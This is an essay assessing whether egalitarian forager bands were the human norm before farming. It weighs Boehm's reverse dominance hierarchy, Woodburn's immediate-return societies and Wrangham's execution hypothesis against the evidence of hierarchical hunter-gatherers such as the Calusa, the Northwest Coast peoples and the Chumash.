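# How universal and how ancient forager egalitarianism was

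## What is being claimed when foragers are called egalitarian

Foragers, or hunter-gatherers, are people who live mainly from wild plants, game and fish. Lee and Daly write in *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Hunters and Gatherers* that virtually all of humanity lived this way until about 12,000 years ago. Many of the foragers whom anthropologists met in the twentieth century lived in bands, which are camp groups of a few dozen people that move often and whose membership keeps changing. These bands had little property and no chief who could give orders. According to a long-standing view in anthropology, nearly all human beings lived like this before farming, so people spent most of their history as rough political equals. Critics think this view is wrong about the past, wrong about the foragers, or too vague to be judged right or wrong.

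Two terms in the dispute come from geology. The Late Pleistocene runs from about 129,000 to 11,700 years ago. The Holocene is the period since then, in which farming spread. An evolutionary anthropologist writing in The Conversation puts the age of anatomically modern humans at roughly 300,000 years, so even the Late Pleistocene covers well under half of their history.

### Man the Hunter and the standard picture

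In 1963 Richard Lee arrived in the northern Kalahari to study the Ju/'hoansi, whom the older literature calls the !Kung. In *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*, Lee recalls wondering whether people who still hunted and gathered could offer clues to a way of life that had once been universal. In 1966 he and Irven DeVore convened a symposium called Man the Hunter that brought together fieldworkers from five continents, archaeologists and scholars of human evolution. A book of the same name came out in 1968.

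In *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, Singh and Glowacki (2022) trace the prevailing picture of early human society to the opening chapter of Lee and DeVore's book. Lee and DeVore assumed that hunters "live in small groups" and "move around a lot", and derived a whole way of life from these two assumptions. Presumably, they reasoned that people who carry their goods from camp to camp own little, so nobody becomes rich enough that others have reason to obey them. A group that follows its food also has little reason to store it or defend a territory, and people who aren't tied to one place can leave a quarrel before it turns violent.

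Later fieldwork filled this sketch in. Singh and Glowacki, who reject the result, call it the nomadic-egalitarian model and give it five features, which its supporters take to hold for tens of thousands of years before the Holocene and possibly much longer:

1. People lived in bands of up to several dozen, within a wider group of hundreds or a few thousand who shared a language.
2. Bands were mobile and fluid. People stored very little, relied on sharing to get through bad days, and had few possessions and weak notions of property.
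3. Relations were egalitarian, at least among people of similar age and sex. Small differences in wealth kept them so, and so did levelling, meaning whatever people do to stop someone rising above the rest, from gossip and teasing to coordinated violence.
4. Cooperation was small in scale and happened mostly within the band.
5. Nobody farmed or managed animal populations.

Only one of the model's five features is about politics. A settled village of equals would not fit the model, and neither would a band of equals that tended wild plants.

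Lee and DeVore, who edited the symposium volume *Man the Hunter*, were less sure of this picture than many of their later readers. They remark that not all hunters live in bands, citing the large non-agricultural societies of the Northwest Coast of North America, and add that some Palaeolithic societies in France and European Russia may have operated on a similar scale. They also worried about their sample, because the best-known cases, such as the Netsilik of the Arctic and the !Kung, came from the harder parts of each region. They thought foragers in rich environments were probably a better guide to the conditions in which humans evolved. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) describes a less cautious tradition of writers who reasoned that because strong egalitarianism is common among modern foragers, it must have been innate in early human ancestors.

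### Levelled wealth or freedom from domination

Laws (2022), in *Egalitarianism*, finds that anthropologists use the word for both personal autonomy and the sharing out of wealth, sometimes so loosely that it is hard to tell which they mean. Two older definitions, by James Woodburn and Christopher Boehm, differ over which of these the word means.

Woodburn's is the more demanding. He set it out in a 1982 article, "Egalitarian Societies", which P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* quotes at length. He sorted foragers by how soon they consume the product of their work. In an immediate-return system, people eat what they get within days, store almost nothing, and use tools that anyone can replace. In a delayed-return system, they hold assets that yield a return later. Woodburn lists four kinds: valuable equipment such as boats, nets and weirs; stored food; wild herds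 or plants that people have tended; and men's rights to give their female kin in marriage. Nearly all farming is delayed-return, and so are many foraging economies. Delay matters because it makes people depend on one another in specific, binding ways. Someone who has built a weir needs help to work it and allies to protect the catch.

Woodburn compared six immediate-return societies, among them the !Kung, the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo forest and the Batek of Malaysia. He argued that their members systematically eliminate distinctions of wealth, power and status, except those between the sexes. His general statements cover only adult males unless he says otherwise. His detailed examples make the argument persuasive. A Hadza man who has killed a large animal sits down quietly with the other men and leaves them to notice the blood on his arrow shaft. !Kung hunters belittle their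 own success, and boasters are scorned. In large camps, Hadza men spend more time gambling than getting food. They play mostly for metal-headed arrows, so valued objects keep changing hands without leaving anyone beholden to a giver. They do not bet their bows, so bad luck never deprives a man of his means of feeding himself. Woodburn thought such thorough equality was possible only in immediate-return economies.

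Boehm defines egalitarianism by who gives orders. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he writes of egalitarianism "as opposed to actual equality", and his opening example is Tocqueville's America, where people of unequal means insisted on being political equals. Boehm holds that the desire to dominate never goes away. In an egalitarian society, the ordinary members unite against anyone who acts on it, so that "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong". In a 1993 article, he called such a group a reverse dominance hierarchy. He too says that the equality of bands often applies more to men than to women.

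These definitions pick out different societies. A village with one rich man whom nobody obeys is egalitarian by Boehm's definition but not by Woodburn's. Boehm's article, as excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, maintains that most egalitarian peoples are not foragers or nomads, since many gardeners and herders also keep their leaders weak. The choice of definition changes what counts as evidence about the past. An Ice Age storage pit would be evidence against its diggers having been equals in Woodburn's sense, but nearly irrelevant to whether anyone ruled them.

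A minimal definition is enough for most of the argument about prehistory: a society is egalitarian when no adult can command others or deny them a living. Taken literally, this also applies between husbands and wives, which is more than either Woodburn or Boehm set out to show.

### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who calls foragers egalitarian may be making any of four claims: that recent foragers are egalitarian, that nearly all Pleistocene humans were, that people actively enforced this equality, or that it lasted long enough to shape the motives humans inherit. Boehm defends all four. They need different evidence, and each can be true while the next is false.

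The claim that recent foragers are egalitarian is well supported for particular peoples, most of them immediate-return, but doubtful for foragers in general. Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, searched a large database of ethnographies for passages on status and stratification among foragers worldwide. The search returned 1,280 paragraphs on 73 cultures. In the first 400 that they coded, hierarchy came up more often than egalitarianism. They warn that their search terms may have tilted the result, which seems right, since a search for "social stratification" will tend to return passages that describe it. They then coded 666 observations from four African groups, because African foragers had looked the most consistently egalitarian. People in these groups maintained equality through frequent moves, open access to resources and information, wide sharing, leaders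 who could not coerce, decisions by consensus, and pressure on anyone who broke the norms. The one group with a more delayed-return economy used fewer of these methods.

Even if every forager society anthropologists have visited were egalitarian, chiefs could still have been common in the Pleistocene. People on rich estuaries might have lived under hereditary leaders while people in dry country lived in bands. If farmers later seized the estuaries, a visitor in 1960 would meet only the bands. Lee and DeVore describe something close to this process. By 1500, they write, the hunters' remaining land lay largely at the edges of the continents and in inaccessible interiors.

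Even if everyone in the Pleistocene lived as an equal, it would not follow that people actively kept things that way. A family that has to carry all it owns to a new camp every few weeks will stay poor whether or not its neighbours mock the ambitious. Boehm (1993) credits the anthropologist Morton Fried with the general form of this idea, which he calls automatic levelling, where outside circumstances limit hierarchy whatever people intend. Woodburn's evidence from living foragers shows that the burden of carrying cannot be the whole explanation for them, because the sanctions he recorded against accumulating things apply even to beads, arrowheads and arrow poison, which weigh next to nothing. This suggests that the Hadza and similar groups enforce equality, but it leaves open whether Ice Age people did too.

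Finally, enforcement could be real and ancient without leaving any trace in human nature, because children might learn the rules of an egalitarian camp afresh in every generation, as they learn its language. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, tested whether Hadza sharing comes from an intrinsic desire for fairness, and found that participants disliked inequality mainly when they were on the losing side of it. A camp can look very equal from outside when each person defends their own share. The result weakens theories of inborn fairness more than it weakens Boehm's, because the motive he thinks people inherit is resentment of being bossed around, and a person can resent that while being happy to have more than others.

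Boehm's claim about motives also depends on his claim about the Pleistocene, since selection needs time to work. He writes in his opening chapter that it is a "major assumption" that humans were egalitarian for thousands of generations, an assumption he takes from the anthropologist Bruce Knauft.

### Parity of power and political equality

Rough parity is a spread of individual power small enough that a few weaker people together, or one by stealth, can defeat the strongest. It often occurs alongside egalitarianism but is distinct from it. Woodburn's evidence for rough parity among foragers is rather convincing. Every man among the !Kung, Hadza, Mbuti and Batek has access to hunting weapons, which can kill people as well as game. The Hadza recognise the danger of being shot while asleep in camp or ambushed alone in the bush, and Woodburn judged that nobody could effectively guard against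 ambush. In his survey, Boehm adds that a !Kung community may execute an extremely aggressive man, and that a band can do this easily when its target has no bodyguards or loyal police.

Egalitarianism is a political outcome that people living under parity may or may not achieve. Boehm dates the spread of chiefdoms to about five thousand years ago, and some of them grew into the first civilisations, which were often despotic. Equality disappeared under those rulers, although parity between individuals survived. Their subjects had the same bodies as band hunters, and a king without his guards was as easy to kill as anyone else. But he had followers who would fight for him and people who could not eat without his permission.

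Proof of a Pleistocene aristocracy would refute the idea that all early humans were egalitarian, but it would not disprove rough physical parity between people. Egalitarianism depends more on this parity than the reverse. If one member of a camp could overpower all the others and never needed to sleep, teasing and ostracism would restrain that person only as long as he or she chose to tolerate them.

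### The four positions

Boehm and Knauft hold that egalitarian bands were the human norm for thousands of generations before farming, and Boehm adds that their members deliberately kept them egalitarian. Singh and Glowacki instead propose a diverse histories model, in which Late Pleistocene societies ranged from egalitarian bands to large, settled and stratified communities. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), stress that some foragers switched between hierarchy and equality with the seasons, which makes it hard to name any one political order as the original. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden, in *Egalitarianism is not Equality* (2025), object to the usual meaning of "egalitarian" because they find inequality in every society given that label. They would reserve the term for societies in which most individuals secure their own resources, status and autonomy.

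## The case that egalitarian bands were the ancestral norm

Pleistocene politics left almost no direct traces, so supporters of the case for egalitarian bands reason backwards from recent foragers. They describe how these foragers keep one another in check, look for the conditions that explain this behaviour, and argue that most Pleistocene people lived under the same conditions. Lee and Woodburn described particular peoples in detail, as did Frank Marlowe, an anthropologist who worked among the Hadza from the 1990s. Boehm compared societies and contributed most of the evolutionary theory.

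### Boehm's survey of 48 societies

Before Boehm, most anthropologists explained equality by automatic levelling of the kind Fried described. Boehm's 1993 paper, in the extracts that P2P Foundation reprints, lists many of their proposals. Colin Turnbull, who studied the Mbuti, thought that nobody could gain much authority in a band whose membership kept changing. Other writers pointed to scattered food among foragers, gambling among gardeners and the risks of owning cattle among herders. Boehm objected that each proposal covers only some egalitarian peoples. He argued that all egalitarian peoples have small local groups and an ideology of equality, and that none of the existing theories treated either as a cause.

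This reasoning has a gap, because herders might be equal for one reason and hunters for another, and then no single cause would turn up everywhere. But Boehm also had positive evidence that people deliberately kept their leaders weak. Lee had described !Kung followers doing this in 1979, and James Howe had reported something similar among the Cuna, a settled people of Panama. Boehm searched the ethnographic literature for more examples.

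Boehm ended up with 48 societies around the world, from small hunting bands to settled chiefdoms. He wanted accounts of ordinary members acting on purpose against a leader, or against someone who hoped to become one, and he left out killings whose purpose was doubtful. For example, the Gebusi of New Guinea killed supposed sorcerers, whom they regarded as unusually aggressive. Boehm set this case aside, although it looks like levelling, because Knauft, who had studied the Gebusi, did not think they were consciously picking out aggressive people.

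The sanctions he found run from mild to lethal. People criticise or mock a man who puts on airs, and if he gives orders, they ignore them. They may desert a bossy leader, depose him or, at the extreme, kill him. SIUE's *Boehm*, a set of teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, adds cool greetings, ostracism and expulsion to the list. According to the notes, a leader is usually a successful person with a forceful character, and followers want him to be generous and modest, not bossy.

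Reports of groups killing their own members come from several continents. Aborigines in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura of central Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic by handing him over to an Arunta vengeance party. In South America, the Yaruro killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. Arctic peoples collectively killed repeat murderers. The offences differ, and only the Arnhem Land reports clearly concern domination. These cases are better evidence that small groups can kill their own members than that they do so to preserve equality.

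*Current Anthropology* printed the paper with comments from eight scholars, among them Knauft, the Kalahari ethnographer Susan Kent and Keith Otterbein, a specialist in statistical comparison between cultures. The sample is the paper's weakest part. Boehm did not choose his 48 societies at random. He could use a society only if an ethnographer had recorded an act of levelling, and ethnographers vary widely in what they record. One might live in a camp for years and record many quarrels, while another spends a season collecting kinship terms. Neighbouring peoples also borrow customs from each other, so the sample may contain fewer than 48 independent cases.

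The survey can still establish that deliberate levelling occurs in many widely separated places, but it cannot show what share of small societies practise it or how much difference it makes. Subjects of kings also mock their rulers, ignore their orders and occasionally murder them, so showing that these acts produce equality would require knowing how much more common or effective they are where leaders are weak.

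Boehm argued that ethnographies can lack any mention of levelling because, when followers are alert and leaders know it, control becomes so routine that an outsider hardly notices it. This is plausible, because a man who expects ridicule for giving orders will not give any, and the ethnographer will have no ridicule to report. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because a thorough ethnography that reports no levelling no longer counts against it.

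For *Moral Origins* (2012), Boehm built a more systematic database. He limited it to foragers whose way of life he judged close to that of the Late Pleistocene, which excluded settled groups, and coded 50 societies in detail. He found reports of capital punishment in about half of them. He suspected the true share was higher, because colonial governments treated such executions as murder and people learned not to talk about them.

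### Insulted meat and the killing of /Twi

In the 1960s Lee bought the largest ox he could find for the Christmas feast of the Ju/'hoansi (!Kung). For days they told him that it was a bag of bones and that everyone would go hungry, but it turned out to be thick with fat. When Lee asked why they had insulted it, he learned that they treat every successful hunter this way. *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) quotes their explanation that a boaster's pride will someday make him kill somebody, so they call his meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle".

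The explanation matters more to Boehm's argument than the custom does. Lee's informant described a shared policy and the danger it guards against, which is more than one would expect if levelling were automatic. But this is one person's account, given to a foreigner, and people are sometimes wrong about why their customs exist.

Lee also recorded how the Ju/'hoansi killed a man whom mockery would not have stopped. /Twi had already killed at least two people when his neighbours ambushed him in daylight and wounded him fatally. In Lee's account, the men kept shooting poisoned arrows into him until he looked like a porcupine. After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears. Lee interpreted this as a way of sharing responsibility. It presumably also made revenge harder, since no relative could single out one killer. Boehm's 1993 paper describes the same danger of revenge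 in feuding societies, where killing an aggressive man brings retaliation from his clan unless the clan kills him itself.

/Twi was a murderer, not an aspiring chief, and a community might kill a murderer without caring about equality. Boehm separates the two cases less sharply. In *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, Boehm (2000) describes a moral community as a large political coalition that will use force, if it must, against members who prey on the others, and he counts bullying among the behaviours it exists to suppress. Whatever the neighbours' motive for killing /Twi, the same means would have worked against a tyrant without armed followers.

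### From living bands to the Late Pleistocene

The argument from these cases to the distant past has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mobile foragers on several continents have much the same politics.
2. Shared conditions explain the resemblance: few people on the land, little stored food, and camps that anyone can leave.
3. Most Pleistocene people lived under those conditions.
4. So most Pleistocene people were probably egalitarian.

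Boehm states the first premise strongly. He grants that bands vary a good deal in how they organise themselves and get their food, but he finds mobile bands "remarkably uniform" in their social, moral and political life. Their members share the meat of large animals, condemn much the same offences across continents, and tolerate very little leadership. He again means equality among men, and he sets aside domination within families. Thomson and colleagues' early finding that passages on hierarchy outnumber those on equality suggests that the exceptions should be counted before readers accept the word "uniform". It does not refute Boehm, because they searched for foragers in general and he excludes the settled ones.

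Lee and Woodburn did most to explain how living conditions keep people equal, and Marlowe's work on the Hadza shows the importance of being able to leave. A Hadza who finds someone overbearing can move to another camp. Suppose a headman demands a share of everything a family catches. If the family can walk to a cousin's camp in two days and feed itself on arrival, it loses only about two days' food by leaving, so it has no reason to accept demands that would take more than that. But if its winter supply of dried salmon is in the headman's village, the family may starve if it leaves, and he can demand a great deal. Low population density helps because it gives people somewhere to go. This mechanism would have limited a would-be ruler 50,000 years ago as much as it does now, whatever the local customs were.

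Boehm, however, had argued in 1993 that conditions such as open country do not explain equality on their own. If he is right, members of a Pleistocene band also had to gossip about absent people, agree on rules and plan together against someone stronger than any of them, all of which takes language. SIUE's notes list two further requirements. One is the political intelligence to form stable alliances, which apes also have. The other is "actuarial intelligence", a rough sense of how a practice such as meat sharing benefits people over many occasions. Boehm's version of the argument can therefore apply only to periods when people had these capacities, whereas a version based only on low density and easy exit could apply to earlier periods.

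The evidence for the third premise is thin. In the 2000 paper, Boehm describes anatomically modern humans as nomads who hunted and gathered in bands of probably at least thirty people, a size he takes from the psychologist Robin Dunbar. They sometimes buried their dead and seem to have cared for the injured. He finds no sign of settled life 100,000 or even 25,000 years ago. Boehm calls this a "very minimal social portrait" and concedes that little of it, apart from group size, bears on social control. He therefore infers their politics from living foragers who share their way of life. If some Pleistocene communities did settle down, as Singh and Glowacki think, the inference fails for those communities but still holds for the mobile ones.

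Boehm sometimes uses a broader rule. *The Inverted Pyramid* (2011), a review of *Hierarchy in the Forest*, quotes his statement that an egalitarian political style is "highly predictable" wherever people live in small groups that run their own affairs. Because this rule doesn't depend on moving camp, it predicts equality even in a Pleistocene fishing village of eighty people, which the argument from mobility doesn't cover. It also fits his observation that people who settle down often remain suspicious of authority. But it is hard to reconcile with the Northwest Coast of North America, where villages that answered to no outside power had chiefs and slaves. The argument from mobility is much safer, though it covers fewer people.

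### The U-shaped history

In Boehm's account, hierarchy was strong among humans' ape ancestors, weakened in egalitarian forager bands, and grew again with chiefdoms and states. Knauft had drawn attention to this U-shaped path in 1991.

Boehm reconstructs the ape end of the curve by comparing living species. If humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all have a trait, their last common ancestor, which he dates to about five million years ago, probably had it too. All three species compete for status, form political coalitions, and have flexible innate tendencies to dominate and to submit. Richard Wrangham, a Harvard primatologist, had made a similar comparison in 1987 but did not assess dominance hierarchies. Humans were hard to place at the time because many scholars thought hunter-gatherers were equal by nature. But chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas all live in hierarchies, so a hierarchical ancestor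 is a fairly safe inference even if humans are an exception.

Nobody has dated the drop in hierarchy. Boehm thinks that full moral communities probably arrived in the Late Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, as modern humans emerged. SIUE's notes say that the necessary mental abilities began to develop as early as *Homo erectus*, 1.5 million years ago, and were fully developed by about 200,000 years ago. If the later date is right, the egalitarian period at the bottom of the U covers some 4 per cent of the time since the common ancestor. That is still about 8,000 generations of 25 years, long enough for Boehm to give it a role in evolution.

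Boehm offers two reasons why the drop happened. One is that animals with a strong urge to dominate also dislike being dominated, so subordinates always have a motive to rebel, and language let them do it together. The other is that sharing meat makes the supply steadier. A hunter who kills a large animal on one day in ten has no fresh kill on 90 per cent of days if he relies on his own kills. If ten such hunters pool their catch and their luck is independent, the camp has no fresh kill on about 35 per cent of days. A bully who takes most of the meat ruins this arrangement for the others, so they have a practical reason to stop him. Boehm therefore suggests that bullying, rather than incest, may have been the first behaviour that humans condemned as immoral. According to SIUE's notes, the new order could also have spread by imitation, as climate swings between 132,000 and 72,000 years ago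 pushed bands into contact. All of this is reasonable speculation, and no archaeological find confirms it.

In Boehm's account, hierarchy returned because the urge behind it had never gone away. Once people settled in larger groups and stopped insisting on equality, ambitious men could rise quickly, and a capable leader of a large group benefited the others. In a passage in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, Boehm warns those who study the first states to remember the "potentially explosive political tension" inside any reverse dominance hierarchy. He also says that over the past few centuries, some societies have had sporadic but considerable success in reversing the trend towards hierarchy.

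Boehm challenges the obvious rival account, that humans are egalitarian by nature and farming corrupted them, by comparing humans with other animals. Squirrel monkeys have little inborn tendency to dominate or submit, so they live as equals without effort. Human foragers need constant vigilance and occasional killing to stay equal, which suggests that they are suppressing such a tendency. The argument is persuasive about living foragers. As an account of all human history it is too flexible, because it can fit any political order by attributing hierarchy to the urges and equality to levelling. The idea still has some empirical content because ethnographers have seen people level one another, so the middle of the curve does not depend on the theory alone.

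### What levelling may have done to inherited motives

Thousands of generations of levelling could have changed people genetically. High-ranking apes tend to have more offspring. Boehm argues that rank makes little difference to reproduction in an egalitarian band, and that a man who tries to dominate others risks ridicule, expulsion or death. Genes that favour antisocial aggression should then become rarer.

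Boehm also claims, more controversially, that levelling made natural selection between groups more effective. The usual objection to such selection is that a generous person may help their group but loses out to selfish people inside it, so generosity disappears faster than generous groups can spread. Levelling reduces the advantage of selfish people within the band. Consensus decisions also make members of a band behave alike, which increases the differences between bands. Reviewing *Hierarchy in the Forest* for American Scientist (2000), the biologist Ryan Earley found the argument logical and convincing but thought it needed further attention and debate.

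Boehm's own description of bands makes one part of his theory, selection between groups, harder to believe. He says that families move back and forth between bands, and that bands mix relatives with non-relatives. This movement makes equality easy to maintain, but it also carries genes between bands, so neighbouring bands should differ little genetically and selection between them can have little effect. In *Moral Origins* he relied more on social selection, in which individuals who can't control themselves lose partners, reputation and sometimes their lives. This can work even if bands constantly exchange members.

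Boehm's "ambivalence model" holds that an egalitarian past left people with conflicting motives. American Scientist describes the model as a tug of war between the tendency to dominate, emotional resentment of being dominated, and altruistic moral codes. The evidence for it is that people everywhere seem to have these motives and that they would make sense as products of such a past. But they would also be consistent with a past in which people lived under chiefs and resented them.

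### Wrangham's execution hypothesis

In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), Wrangham argues that planned killing made humans milder-tempered. He separates reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat or insult, from proactive aggression, which a person plans in pursuit of a goal. Humans are remarkably low in reactive aggression and high in proactive aggression. Chimpanzees in the same community come to blows hundreds of times more often than people in a village do, by his estimate, but humans are very good at planning a killing. In his account, once language let men conspire, they could kill a violent man at little risk to themselves. Over perhaps 300,000 years of such executions, men who flew into rages left fewer descendants.

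Wrangham's physical evidence is a comparison between humans and domesticated animals, which often have shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller differences between the sexes than their wild relatives. *Homo sapiens* differs from earlier humans in some of the same ways, so he infers that our ancestors domesticated themselves. He also relies on a Soviet experiment in which breeders selected foxes only for tameness and got floppy ears and patchy coats as well. Critics have pointed out that the foxes descended from Canadian farm stock that already had some of these traits. The comparison between humans and domestic animals is suggestive, but smaller faces have many possible causes, and we cannot tell from skulls whether groups killed their aggressive men, as Wrangham proposes.

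A rough calculation suggests that even rare executions could have reduced aggression substantially over many generations. Suppose that groups kill the most aggressive 1 per cent of men, each after he has had half the children he would otherwise have had, and that 40 per cent of the variation in this kind of aggression is heritable. Geneticists estimate the change per generation as R = h²S, where h² is the heritable share of the variation and S is the difference between the population's average aggression and the average among parents, weighted by how many children they have. Here S is about 0.0067 standard deviations, after halving because only men are killed, so R is about 0.0027. Over a thousand generations this would come to 2.7 standard deviations, an enormous change, though it would slow down as heritable variation ran out.

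The hypothesis is weakest where the calculation assumes that groups reliably kill the hot-tempered. If the Gebusi were not consciously choosing aggressive people when they killed supposed sorcerers, the victims of similar killings elsewhere may have been merely unlucky or unpopular. Violent men might also have won extra wives before anyone stopped them, which would have selected for aggression. Ethnographic reports of executions show that foragers can do what Wrangham describes, but not how often Pleistocene people did it or whether their victims were hot-tempered.

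Even if Wrangham is right, his hypothesis supports Boehm less than it might appear to. A coalition of men that can safely kill any individual can suppress a bully, but it can also dominate women, young men and anyone without allies. Wrangham thinks such coalitions became very powerful. Executions could therefore have made humans less quick-tempered even in societies that were not egalitarian.

### Counter-dominance without a coalition

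David Erdal and Andrew Whiten, psychologists at the University of St Andrews, answered Boehm in *Current Anthropology* in 1994. They agreed that foragers were strikingly egalitarian but doubted that this required the group to act together. They argued that each person resists domination on his or her own behalf, a behavior they call counter-dominance. As human ancestors became better at outwitting and resisting one another, the risks of trying to dominate came to outweigh the benefits. The best strategy was then to stop trying to dominate others while resisting anyone who still tried.

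They explain food sharing in the same way, as vigilant sharing. Each person makes sure of getting at least an equal share and watches that nobody takes more. If everyone does this, the meat ends up evenly divided even though nobody aims for equality. In a 1996 chapter they reviewed the evidence on hunter-gatherers more widely. According to *Health and Income Equity*, an annotated bibliography from the University of Washington, they concluded that hunter-gatherers normally had no social hierarchy and shared more than kinship or the return of favours would explain.

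Some of Boehm's evidence fits their account better than his. His 1993 paper counts the Hadza fear of a stealthy killing as a leveller, but one man with a bow can do that without a coalition. The Hadza experiments, in which people minded inequality mainly when it went against them, also look like vigilant sharing. But the killing of /Twi was a collective act, and insulting a hunter's meat works only if nearly everyone joins in. Boehm (2000) allows for individual retaliation but insists that foragers also share ideals about how their group should live, and that they treat a serious quarrel between two people as everyone's problem.

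Foragers probably do both, so the disagreement is mainly about which is older and which contributes more to keeping bands egalitarian. Counter-dominance requires less language and morality, so it could have begun long before people could meet to discuss a bully. It is also more fragile, because a man who faces only individual opponents can protect himself by winning over a few loyal friends, and the others must then combine against him or submit.

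## The case from hierarchical hunter-gatherers

Boehm excluded foragers with settled villages, large groups and inherited rank or wealth from the database he built for *Moral Origins*. Anthropologists call these people complex hunter-gatherers. Critics of the nomadic-egalitarian model start with them because some had hereditary rulers or slaves while living almost entirely on wild food, which would mean that foraging alone cannot be what keeps people equal. Singh and Glowacki complain that people who study human evolution rarely consider these societies. They cite a survey of biological anthropology textbooks published between 2006 and 2014, in which the archaeologist Jeanne Arnold and colleagues found no mention of complex hunter-gatherers.

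### The Calusa

The Calusa lived on the south-western coast of Florida, and the Spanish described them in the mid-1500s. Singh and Glowacki describe a hereditary sovereign who ruled for life over 50 to 60 villages and collected tribute. His domain stretched from Tampa to Cape Canaveral and down to the Florida Keys, an area larger than Switzerland. The Calusa supported full-time religious and military specialists and built large public works. They planted a little squash and papaya and tended chili peppers, but these added almost nothing to their diet, which came mainly from the water.

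Singh and Glowacki call the Calusa polity a state or a large chiefdom, and it meets none of the definitions of egalitarianism in the dispute. It is harder to tell whether anything like it could have existed before farming. Wengrow and Graeber (2018), in *Many seasons ago*, draw on the anthropologist Fernando Santos-Granero, who counts the Calusa among the "capturing societies" of the American tropics. These peoples held the best land or water in their region and took slaves and tribute from weaker neighbours, which freed some of their own members from getting food. Some of the Calusa's neighbours farmed. To the extent that tribute from farmers supported the Calusa court, no Pleistocene ruler could have maintained a court in the same way.

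The Calusa took so much food from the sea that tribute from farmers was probably not their main support. The large building projects that archaeologists have uncovered make it unlikely that the Spanish invented the Calusa king, although Spanish officers had some reason to report one because they wanted a king to negotiate with.

### Ranked houses and slaves on the Northwest Coast

The peoples of the Northwest Coast, which runs from southern Alaska to Oregon, include the Tlingit and the Haida. *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli 2022) describes these peoples in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They had no domesticated food. A typical group had a few dozen to several hundred members. They spent at least half the year together in a winter village of cedar-plank longhouses and split into smaller working parties in the warmer months. The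 core of the group was close kin under a hereditary chief, and more distant relatives and unrelated people lived with them.

Salmon supplied half the diet or more in most of these societies. Each run lasted only a month or two, and people caught most of the fish at the mouths of streams. During a run there were more fish than a group could clean and dry in time, so its winter food depended on how many workers it had. The leading family owned the fishing site and directed the work. It also owned stored food, titles, crests and songs, and its members said that a spirit had granted these things to their remote ancestors. In most groups a fishing site passed to one heir, usually the next chief. When food ran short, the titled families ate much better than everyone else.

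Below the nobles and commoners were slaves, who had been captured in raids or born to slaves. They did most of the drudge work, and their owners could kill them. Their numbers are uncertain. Leland Donald, whose *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America* (1997) is the fullest study, suggested that many nineteenth-century communities held enough slaves to count as large-scale slave systems, but he had low confidence in some of his figures. *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, a paper on why people accept leaders, puts slaves at 7 to 15 per cent of a typical community. For the Makah of Cape Flattery, in what is now Washington State, the historian Maxine Berg cites Joshua Reid's estimate of 20 to 40 per cent of a village. Berg discusses slavery in connection with the European fur trade, which may have increased it, so the higher figures may not apply to earlier centuries.

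Chiefs had much less power over commoners. Commoners could move to any group where they had relatives, so a chief who pushed them too hard lost the workers he needed for the next salmon run. Angelbeck and Grier (2012) describe chiefly authority as "power to" organise willing followers rather than "power over" them. They conclude that neither the usual model of a chiefdom nor an egalitarian model fits these societies. Much the same people could therefore live under rather weak leadership while practising one of the harshest forms of domination on others.

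This system was not very old. *Assessing population dynamics in the Central Salish Sea* places the change from earned to inherited rank around the Salish Sea, between Vancouver Island and the mainland, between about 3,200 and 1,000 years ago. Large plank-house villages, food storage and owned resources appeared in the same period. People had fished for salmon long before that. In a conference abstract, *Dimensions, Links, and Scales in the Behavioral Ecology of Inequality*, Smith and Codding (2023) say their theory still has to explain the long lag between the first use of salmon and hereditary inequality. The lag makes it harder to infer from evidence of seafood eating in the Ice Age that there were chiefs then, because people can live beside a rich and defensible resource for thousands of years before anyone turns it into inherited power.

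### The Chumash and their canoes

The Chumash lived around the Santa Barbara Channel in southern California, on the mainland and the Channel Islands. They had large coastal villages and hereditary chiefs, and they used shell beads as money. Islanders made the beads and traded them for food and goods from the mainland. The trade crossed miles of open sea in plank canoes, which took skill and a great deal of labour to build, and which only wealthy people could afford to own.

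In 1992, Arnold argued that chiefs on the islands rose by controlling the canoes and the specialists who made beads. She placed their rise in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, when she thought a warmer sea had made food less reliable. The Chumash case differs from that of the salmon rivers because the resource worth controlling was a means of transport. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli allow for such cases by extending their theory of inequality from patches of land or water to trade networks and specialised technology.

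The Chumash were not typical of California. In most of the region, according to Smith and colleagues, chiefs had some administrative duties but little wealth or power, and there was no aristocracy or slavery. Chumash inequality was itself mild compared with that of the Calusa or the Tlingit, since a rich canoe owner could refuse to carry someone's goods but could not sell people.

### Thirty-four regions

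Singh and Glowacki compiled a table of settled or partly settled foragers from 34 regions of the world to show that such peoples were not anomalies. The table includes shellfish gatherers on the South African coast, eel fishers in south-eastern Australia, and hunters of wild camelids in the high Andes. Farmers later populated many of these regions, including Japan and the Nile Valley.

The table is much better evidence against constant movement than against equality. Singh and Glowacki mark reduced mobility in all 34 rows, but inequality in only 17 and large groups in 15. Eight of the rows come from Africa, where most of human evolution took place, and only one of those eight is marked for inequality, for people who lived on the southern coast between 4,500 and 2,000 years ago. Five rows reach back before the Holocene, and two of these are marked for inequality: the early Natufians of the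 eastern Mediterranean, who gathered wild cereals, and big-game hunters on the Russian Plain.

Singh and Glowacki give a mark in the table for large differences in wealth, formal ranks or coercive authority. Only coercive authority clearly violates Boehm's kind of egalitarianism, so a mark does not mean that somebody ruled. People in a case with a blank may still have been unequal, because shell heaps last longer than evidence of who gave orders. The figure of 17 out of 34 is also not a rate for foragers in general, because Singh and Glowacki chose the cases for being settled.

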